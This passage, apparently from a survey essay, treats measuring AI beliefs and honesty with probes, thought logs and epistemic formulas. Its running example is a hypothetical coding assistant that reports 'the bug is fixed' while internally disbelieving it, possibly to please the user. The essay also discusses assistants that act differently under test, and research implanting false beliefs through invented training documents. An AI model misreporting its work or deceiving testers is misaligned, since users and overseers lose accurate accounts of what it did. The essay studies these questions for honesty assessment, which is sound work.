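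Of the conditions for belief, use by the model best distinguishes a belief from information that is merely present. A network's activations may contain information that no later step relies on, and a probe can read it as easily as information the model uses. To test for use, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the belief had changed.

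### Negation, conjunction and "if"

Negation is the first test of coherence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) cites a finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that probes trained on affirmative statements don't generalize to negated ones.

The two-direction model in *Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The model's activations for a statement are then roughly

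μ + τ·t_G + τπ·t_P

where μ is an average, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction that depends on polarity. The product τπ is 1 exactly when the statement would be true with the "not" removed. So in the false statement "Paris is not in France", t_P reflects the truth of "Paris is in France".

True and false affirmative statements differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn roughly that direction. True and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The probe's response to the truth of a negated statement is the dot product of these two directions, |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative, and the probe scores false negated statements above true ones.

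The remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements and keep only t_G. *Social Priors* found that this direction separated true from false statements in Qwen3-32B with an AUROC of 1.0, both among affirmative statements and among negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* had suggested that success under negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe, and a perfect score on a more recent model is compatible with that. Separating the two directions also helped detect lies in realistic scenarios, where the method in *Truth is Universal* recognised 91% of 49 clear lies and an ordinary probe trained on the same statements recognised 57%.

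*Truth is Universal* also applied its probes to statements joined by "and" or "or", although the training data contained no such statements. A probe can classify these statements correctly and still be incoherent. For example, if p and q are both true, a probe that scores each at 0.90 and p ∧ q at 0.95 classifies all three correctly, but confidence in a conjunction should never exceed confidence in either of its parts.

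The nearest evidence on "if" concerns conditional belief. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed supporting, contradicting and negated sentences before a target sentence and measured how a probe's score for the target changed. If p comes first and q is the target, the score resembles the conditional belief B(q | p). They also moved the first sentence's representation along the truth direction and checked whether the target's representation moved with it. The probes generally responded to related sentences, but often to irrelevant ones too.

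We can't tell from the experiment whether the model supposes the first sentence or accepts it. The difference matters for sentences about the model's own beliefs, as it did for "If Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it". Putting one sentence after another is also different from joining them with "if", so a probe could score "the bug is fixed" highly after "the tests pass" and still fail on "if the tests pass, the bug is fixed".

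*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows that researchers need to measure conditional beliefs even when they have measured plain ones carefully. It compares internal states produced in different ways, such as by a summary in the model's memory, a system prompt or a direct change to the activations. Two states can yield the same answer now and rest on the same amount of evidence, but respond differently to new evidence. Similarly, the reviewers who trusted the tests and those who distrusted them shared their plain beliefs but differed in B(f | t). The paper counts two states as the same belief only if they agree in every measurement, both now and after the same new evidence. It also finds that the largest models are no closer to the evidence than the smallest.

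### Whole propositions and other agents' beliefs

The probes described so far score a sentence that the researcher supplies. To apply a formula such as ∀p(Ap → Bp), an assessor would like a probe that outputs propositions. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) took an early step towards this, using stories about beakers of coloured liquid. To find out what the third beaker contains at the end of a story, the probe averages the model's activations at the words that first described that beaker. It then compares the average with representations of propositions of the form "the third beaker has this much of that colour" and picks the best match.

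This method can only choose from a list. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, proposes a programme for recording a system's attitudes. It describes a more flexible approach from 2024 by Feng and colleagues. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third step matches each name to a country, giving propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Chalmers points out that probing relies on information that correlates with the world, which doesn't show that the model uses it. In both experiments, the text also determines what is true of Greg or the beaker, so a probe may be detecting the content of the story, which a model could represent without believing it.

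The same caution applies to beliefs about other agents. In a standard test, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in 2024 Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the activations of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, as they processed such stories. The probes found both Maxi's belief and the belief of a reader who knows everything. Changing the activations along the directions the probes identified changed the models' performance, even on tasks that the probes had not been trained for. This is evidence that the models use what the probes detect, which most studies of truth probes don't provide.

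A more recent experiment suggests that the two beliefs are not stored separately. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested several models, including four sizes of Qwen2.5, on texts in which Anna believes that a cup is blue when it is really red. According to the paper, both kinds of value share one slot, and the difference lies in how the model routes a question to a value. A question that mentioned neither belief nor reality got the real colour by default.

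If U stands for a character's or user's beliefs, these experiments show that models represent something like Uf separately from f. But "reality" here means what is true in the story, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model keeps a user's real opinions separate from its own view of the world, as BUf ∧ B¬f requires. Also, when the text states Anna's belief outright, a probe can succeed by tracking which colour the text attaches to her name. The version in which the model must infer her belief from what she saw is a better test.

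### Beliefs implanted by training

To separate belief from truth, researchers need a model that believes something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to create one by implanting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. They compared three methods:

- a persuasive system prompt
- a direct edit to the model's weights
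- further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world where the claim is true

They judged each belief by three standards. The belief should affect related tasks. For instance, a model that thinks cakes bake at 450°F should use that figure when it writes code for a smart oven. The belief should also survive scrutiny, including four rounds of debate with a model that argues against it. Finally, the model's activations should represent the belief the same way they represent ordinary facts.

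Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Beliefs instilled by training on documents mostly survived, even when the model was told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic science.

The standard truth probes did not distinguish prompted models from models trained on documents. In both cases, they classified most of the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false. Since the prompted models abandoned the claims so easily, a probe's classification of a claim as true may show only that the claim is consistent with the text in the model's context.

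Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, implanting 20 true and 20 false claims and searching for any direction that separated the false ones from genuine facts. Such a direction identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones implanted by training, including all those about events after the end of the model's original training data. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

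The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. If p is the law, measuring B by the first task gives Bp and by the second gives B¬p. Neither measurement was faulty, but KD45 does not allow both.

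## Recording a model's assertions and beliefs as formulas

An assessor who records only Bp and B¬p for the model trained on the inverse cube law has recorded a contradiction. If the assessor also notes which task produced each formula, and when, the record shows two measurements that disagree. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* proposes keeping records of this kind for AI systems in general. Many researchers studying the insides of neural networks look for the concepts active at a given moment, but Chalmers argues that we also need to know the proposition and the attitude. The concepts of the bug and of being fixed may both be active whether the assistant represents the bug as fixed or as not fixed, so the concepts alone don't identify the proposition. The attitude matters too, because the assistant might believe that the bug is fixed, aim to fix it, or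 only suppose that it is fixed.

### Thought logs

Chalmers uses the term "thought logging" for the project of listing a system's attitudes over time. A logger would take as input the system's computations and perhaps some facts about its surroundings. In a toy example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

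For the format of an entry, Chalmers goes back to a thought experiment that David Lewis published in 1974. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Each entry would state:

- whether Karl believes or desires something, and to what degree
- the time
- a sentence that expresses the proposition, and the context that fixes its meaning
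- whether the sentence belongs to our language or to Karl's

The last item matters when an assistant hasn't connected tickets 41 and 67, because the entry "Bug 41 is fixed" may then be correct in the assessor's terms but wrong in the assistant's.

Chalmers would allow more attitudes than Lewis's two, including supposition. I can suppose that it's raining, without believing it, to work out whether the match would be cancelled. A fuller log would also give the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. None of this requires the system to have a mind. Chalmers suggests logging attitudes in an undemanding sense, similar to the one in which most people accept that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target.

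Attitudes can be active (occurrent, in philosophers' terms) or standing (dispositional). A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, but only sometimes thinks about it. In a neural network, the activations would encode active judgments and the weights would encode standing beliefs. A probe that reads activations while the assistant writes its summary can therefore record only what is active at that time. To find a standing belief, the assessor has to prompt the model, and the prompt may produce a judgment that the model had not made before.

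This distinction also helps with the inverse cube law. Chalmers thinks that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt has probably made different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. The log would then record a judgment that p during the physics problem and a judgment that ¬p during the criticism, but no standing belief in either. This doesn't violate axiom D, which only forbids believing p and ¬p at the same time.

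### What existing methods could log

Chalmers assessed four methods in early 2025 by asking whether each shows what information a state carries, how the system uses that state, or both. Probes mainly show what information a state carries, and they usually need a separate training run for each proposition.

Causal tracing shows which activations a model uses to recall a fact. Researchers disturb the model's activations at the words "The Eiffel Tower" until it no longer completes a sentence about the tower's location with "Paris". They then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring "Paris" back. They can edit the layer they find so that the model places the tower in Rome and advises tourists to fly there. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so it is doubtful that the edit changed a belief about where the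 tower is. The method also handles only one fact at a time, which researchers must specify in advance.

A sparse auto-encoder is a second network that redescribes a model's activations as a short list of features. The largest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at any moment. Just under half seemed interpretable, with Claude doing the interpreting. This method can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which is necessary for keeping a log. But if the features for "Australia" and "hot" are both active, we still don't know whether the model represents Australia as hot.

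Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is already in sentences and sometimes includes goals and probabilities, so it is the closest thing to a ready-made log of a model's attitudes. But it is often inaccurate about the model's reasons and omits important attitudes. Chalmers concludes that there is not yet a broad and reliable method for producing such a log.

### A log for the coding assistant

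Suppose that an assessor has nevertheless obtained three entries for the coding assistant. The numbers are invented.

| Entry | Source | Content | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | transcript | asserts f, "the bug is fixed" | yes |
| 2 | internal measurement, as the assistant writes f | credence in f | 0.08 |
| 3 | separate measurement | credence in f on the supposition t, "the hidden tests pass" | 0.70 |

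The assessor needs a threshold for belief to turn the assistant's credences into formulas. If those credences obey the laws of probability, the assistant's credence in ¬f is 0.92 and its credence in ¬f given t is 0.30.

Entries 2 and 3 also limit the assistant's credence in t. Its credence in f must be at least its credence that t and f are both true, which is 0.70 times its credence in t. The credence in t is therefore at most 0.08/0.70, or about 0.11. If a further measurement put the credence in t at 0.5, at least one of the numbers would be wrong or the assistant would be incoherent.

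The material conditional t → f is false only if the tests pass and the bug remains. The credence in that outcome is at most 0.30 × 0.114, or about 0.03, so the credence in t → f is at least about 0.97.

| Formula | Credence | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bf | 0.08 | false | false | false |
| B¬f | 0.92 | true | true | false |
| B(f ∣ t) | 0.70 | true | false | false |
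| B(¬f ∣ t) | 0.30 | false | false | false |
| B(t → f) | at least 0.96 | true | true | true |
| Classification of Af | | lie | lie | bluff |

At a threshold of 0.90, the log yields Af ∧ B¬f, so the assistant asserted something it disbelieves. At 0.95, it believes neither f nor ¬f, so the same assertion is a bluff. The assistant fails the honesty formula, ∀p(Ap → Bp), at all three thresholds because it never believes f. An assessor has to defend the choice of threshold to call the assertion a lie, but not to say that the assistant asserted something it didn't believe.

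The log isn't enough to establish K¬f, which also requires an outside check of the code and a reason to think that the assistant wasn't right by luck. But an agent believes whatever it knows, so if the log establishes ¬Bf, then ¬Kf follows without any check of the code.

Conditional belief needs an entry separate from B(t → f), which is true at every threshold in the table mainly because the assistant expects the tests to fail. Calculating the conditional credence by dividing the credence in t ∧ f by the credence in t is unreliable when t is improbable. If these credences are 0.07 and 0.10, an error of 0.02 in the first changes the result from 0.70 to 0.50 or 0.90.

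An assessor can check the honesty formula in full for one finished transcript, because the transcript contains a finite number of assertions. If the formula is a claim about the assistant in general, a single counterexample refutes it, but no finite number of tests can confirm it. An assessor who draws 300 assertions at random and finds that the assistant believes them all can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its assertions violate the formula. That figure covers only the kind of conversation they sampled, and an assistant may behave differently if it detects a test. An apparent counterexample may also be a measurement error. A belief measurement that wrongly reports non-belief 1% of the time will produce about 100 false counterexamples in 10,000 honest assertions.

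### Putting the supposition in the prompt

The assistant can respond in several ways to the sentence "the hidden tests pass", so adding it to the prompt and measuring the assistant's credence in f again may not give entry 3. Suppose its earlier credence was 0.10 in t and 0.07 in t ∧ f.

| What the assistant does with "the hidden tests pass" | New credence in f |
|---|---|
| supposes it | 0.70 |
| learns it and becomes certain of it | 0.70 |
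| treats it as a doubtful report, raising its credence in t to 0.60 | 0.42 |
| ignores it | 0.08 |
| plays along with a story in which the repair succeeded | whatever suits the story, perhaps 0.95 |

Only the first row measures conditional belief directly. Learning gives the same number for a plain fact such as f, but it can give a different one for sentences about the assistant's own beliefs.

In practice, the assistant learns more than t, because it also learns that the user *said* that the tests pass. It may infer from this that the user ran an old version of the code or is eager to close the ticket. Showing it the output of a real test run would remove the doubt about the user's word, but the output contains other information, such as the number of tests. Writing "suppose that the tests pass" makes the intended reading clearer but doesn't guarantee that the assistant adopts it.

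Playing along is hard to detect because it resembles what philosophers call acceptance. In Michael Bratman's sense, accepting a proposition means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that current probes can't separate acceptance from belief, because an accepted proposition also influences what a model says, fits with other propositions and appears across subjects. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

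The assessor can check this by keeping the evidence about the code fixed and changing the consequences of a mistake, such as by saying that the software controls a medical device. If the measured credence in f changes, it was probably not a pure measure of belief. The assessor can also withdraw the supposition and see whether the credence in t returns to 0.10. A truth probe alone isn't enough, because the standard probes classified implanted falsehoods as true even in prompted models that readily gave them up.

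### Reasoning with "if", "might" and "probably"

An assistant that supposes t may still reason badly from it. In an early study, *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang found that every model they tested committed basic fallacies with conditionals and modal words such as "might" and "must". Even the best models gave logically inconsistent judgments.

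More recent models can still fail to apply a condition stated in the prompt. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, gave models pairs of problems with the same premises and conclusion but different rules for which worlds are open from which. For example, suppose p is true at the current world. If openness always runs in both directions, then every world open from the current one has a world open from it where p is true, namely the current world. This need not follow if openness is only reflexive and transitive.

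A model scored a point only if it answered both problems in a pair correctly. Always giving the same answer would score 0%, and choosing by the rule without reading the formula would score 50%. Four of the five models scored between 2.5% and 25.0% when they answered directly, and the fifth, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 65.0%, with many of its errors being answers in the wrong format. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4% answering directly and 88.1% on the same prompts with its reasoning mode on.

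We can't apply these scores directly to entry 3, because supposing that some tests pass is a more familiar task than adopting an unusual rule about possible worlds. But they do give the assessor a reason to be wary of immediate answers. Letting the model reason at length first also has a drawback, because it may then form a new judgment instead of reporting one it already held.

Models also struggle with inferences involving "probably". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions. One invalid inference goes from "Savir will probably be at the party" and "Ashwin will probably be at the party" to "Savir and Ashwin will probably both be at the party". To stop a model from scoring well by favouring one answer, the researchers calculated its accuracy separately for questions where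 "yes" is correct and where "no" is correct, and used the lower figure. Only nine models scored above 0.5, the score expected from coin-flipping. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570. The researchers turned reasoning off or down wherever they could, so the results concern quick answers.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the negation was worded. It averaged 52.3% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" but 33.6% on the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid", and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the drop was 61 percentage points. This may be partly because "Is it not correct that…?" can invite the listener to agree. An assessor who measures B¬f by asking a negated question should try several wordings before recording the answer.

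Models can be judged on more than formal accuracy, since people often infer more from a conditional than it literally means. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, the lawn hasn't been mowed and Mary had said "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". The expected human answer is that Paul didn't get the money. In another, John isn't hungry and Mary says "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". The expected human answer is that there is pizza anyway.

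Some models followed the truth table of the material conditional and missed both inferences, while others applied a single interpretation to every sentence. It is logically correct to answer that we can't tell whether Paul was paid, so the study measures how closely a model's reasoning matches people's rather than whether it is valid. Human-like interpretation and validity both matter for the assistant. A user who says "if the tests pass, close the ticket" probably also means that the ticket should stay open if they fail. The formula t → c, with t for "the tests pass" and c for "the assistant closes the ticket", leaves that out.

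### Translating English into epistemic formulas

So far we have translated the English reports by hand. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that translates sentences about beliefs automatically and then estimates how plausible they are.

They used short animations of a player in a maze who looks for keys hidden in boxes. The player needs the keys to open doors and reach one of four gems. Viewers don't know which gem the player wants or what the player believes about the boxes. One group of people wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, such as "The player thought that box 1 was most likely to contain a red key". Two other groups rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true at various points in the animations. The system produces its own ratings in three steps.

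1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, translates the sentence into a formula. A grammar prevents it from producing anything that isn't well formed.
2. The system considers combinations of a goal, an arrangement of the keys and an initial state of belief. It weights each combination by how well it explains the player's moves, assuming that the player acts fairly rationally.
3. It checks the formula against each combination and adds up the weights of those where the formula is true. It then adjusts the total so that a sentence with no evidence either way gets 0.5.

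The formulas define attitudes by probabilities that the player assigns, with thresholds that Ying and colleagues fitted to the human ratings.

| English | Meaning in the system |
|---|---|
| believes that p | probability of p at least 0.75 |
| believes that p might be true | probability of p at least 0.20 |
| believes that p must be true | probability of p at least 0.95 |
| knows that p | believes p, and p is true |
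| doesn't know that p | doesn't believe p, and p is true |

The last row builds in the presupposition of "know" and is equivalent to our earlier translation, p ∧ ¬Kp, if knowledge is true belief.

The translations matched the researchers' own in meaning 91% of the time. When the same model translated directly into inequalities between probabilities, which can express exactly the same things, the figure fell to 42%. Operators that correspond to English verbs therefore made translation easier.

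The system's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o, the better of the two multimodal models from 2024 that were tested. Fitting the thresholds to the ratings favours the system, but even with the worst-fitting thresholds the correlation was 0.71. A version that assumed the player already knew the location of the keys had a correlation of only 0.10, so a good translation is of little use without an accurate account of what the player believes.

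The system did worst on claims about what the player knew at the start, where the correlation was only 0.31 even with perfect translations. In one animation, the player walks confidently past two boxes towards a third. The system rates it more likely than not that the player knows where the red key is, but people disagree, apparently because the player hasn't looked inside yet. The raters seem to require justification for knowledge, as well as true belief.

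People also adjusted the thresholds to the context and overlooked implications that took several steps to work out. The system's list of operators doesn't include one for conditional belief. One of the sentences that Ying and colleagues collected is about a player who expects a blue key in box 3 if there isn't one in box 1. The system has to treat this as a belief in an ordinary compound formula, which has the problems of the material conditional that we saw in the log.

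This approach would be much harder to apply to a coding assistant. The mazes allowed at most a few thousand combinations of goals, arrangements and beliefs, so the system could check them one by one. A software project allows far more. The method also assumes that behaviour follows roughly rationally from beliefs and goals, and critics of thought logging question how much that assumption can establish.

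### Objections to logging attitudes

Suppose the assistant writes "the bug is fixed" but leaves the ticket open. It may believe that the bug remains and be lying to please the user, or it may use "fixed" to mean only that it has edited the code, in which case it described its work accurately and never asserted f. More evidence about how it uses "fixed" may decide between these interpretations, but W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson argued that incompatible interpretations can fit all the evidence. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies their argument to thought logging. If an agent's beliefs are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs to log, and the result will depend on the interpreter's choices.

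Full access to a network's computations doesn't automatically answer this, because the rival interpretations may fit those too. The abstract suggests resolving it with either stricter constraints on interpretation or a different theory of what determines an agent's beliefs. Chalmers's criteria of information and use could supply such constraints. An assessor can also record only what the remaining interpretations have in common. In the example, both interpretations might include the assistant representing the hidden tests as failing. That would be enough to show that the assistant left out something the user would want to know, but not that it lied.

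Friedman and Duede object that probing a network is like studying a single feather in the hope of discovering flight. They recommend starting with what models do in varied conversations, with different prompts, tools and memories. On their view, we can answer many practical questions about when to trust a model without deciding whether it has beliefs. But they don't reject internal methods, and internal and behavioural evidence can check each other. If the assistant's credence in f is 0.08, it should hesitate to build on the repair and should look for the fault when it has time. If it does neither in any context, the log entry is probably wrong. Behaviour alone can also mislead, since an assistant that conceals its view may behave as if the repair had worked.

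Another objection is that networks may not compute with propositions, or not with ours. According to Friedman and Duede, researchers who probed networks trained on the board game Othello got very different results when they probed for black and white squares than when they probed in terms of whose turn it was. Maps and images also represent the world without being built like sentences. Chalmers replies that a system can have attitudes to propositions without storing sentences, and that a log may record the contents of a map as a set of possible worlds. A description of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better, but a description of beliefs and goals can explain why the system acted and can cover systems that work differently inside.

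That generality means a log of standing beliefs doesn't show whether a network stores a belief or derives it. One network might store "the parser or the cache caused the crash", while another stores only "the parser caused the crash" and derives the disjunction when someone asks. The log records the disjunction for both networks, but if we edit out the belief about the parser, only the first is sure to keep the disjunction. To predict the effect of the edit, we also need the log of mechanisms.

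The same example shows why a log of standing beliefs may never end. If believing p is enough for a standing belief in "p or q", every belief implies infinitely many others. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgments, the most important attitudes, or answers to particular queries. Another option is to log a standing belief only if the model can make it active within a set amount of computation. An assessment of honesty can use queries, because ∀p(Ap → Bp) requires measuring belief only in what the assistant asserted. Those assertions can't supply the queries for a search for everything the assistant believes and has *not* said.
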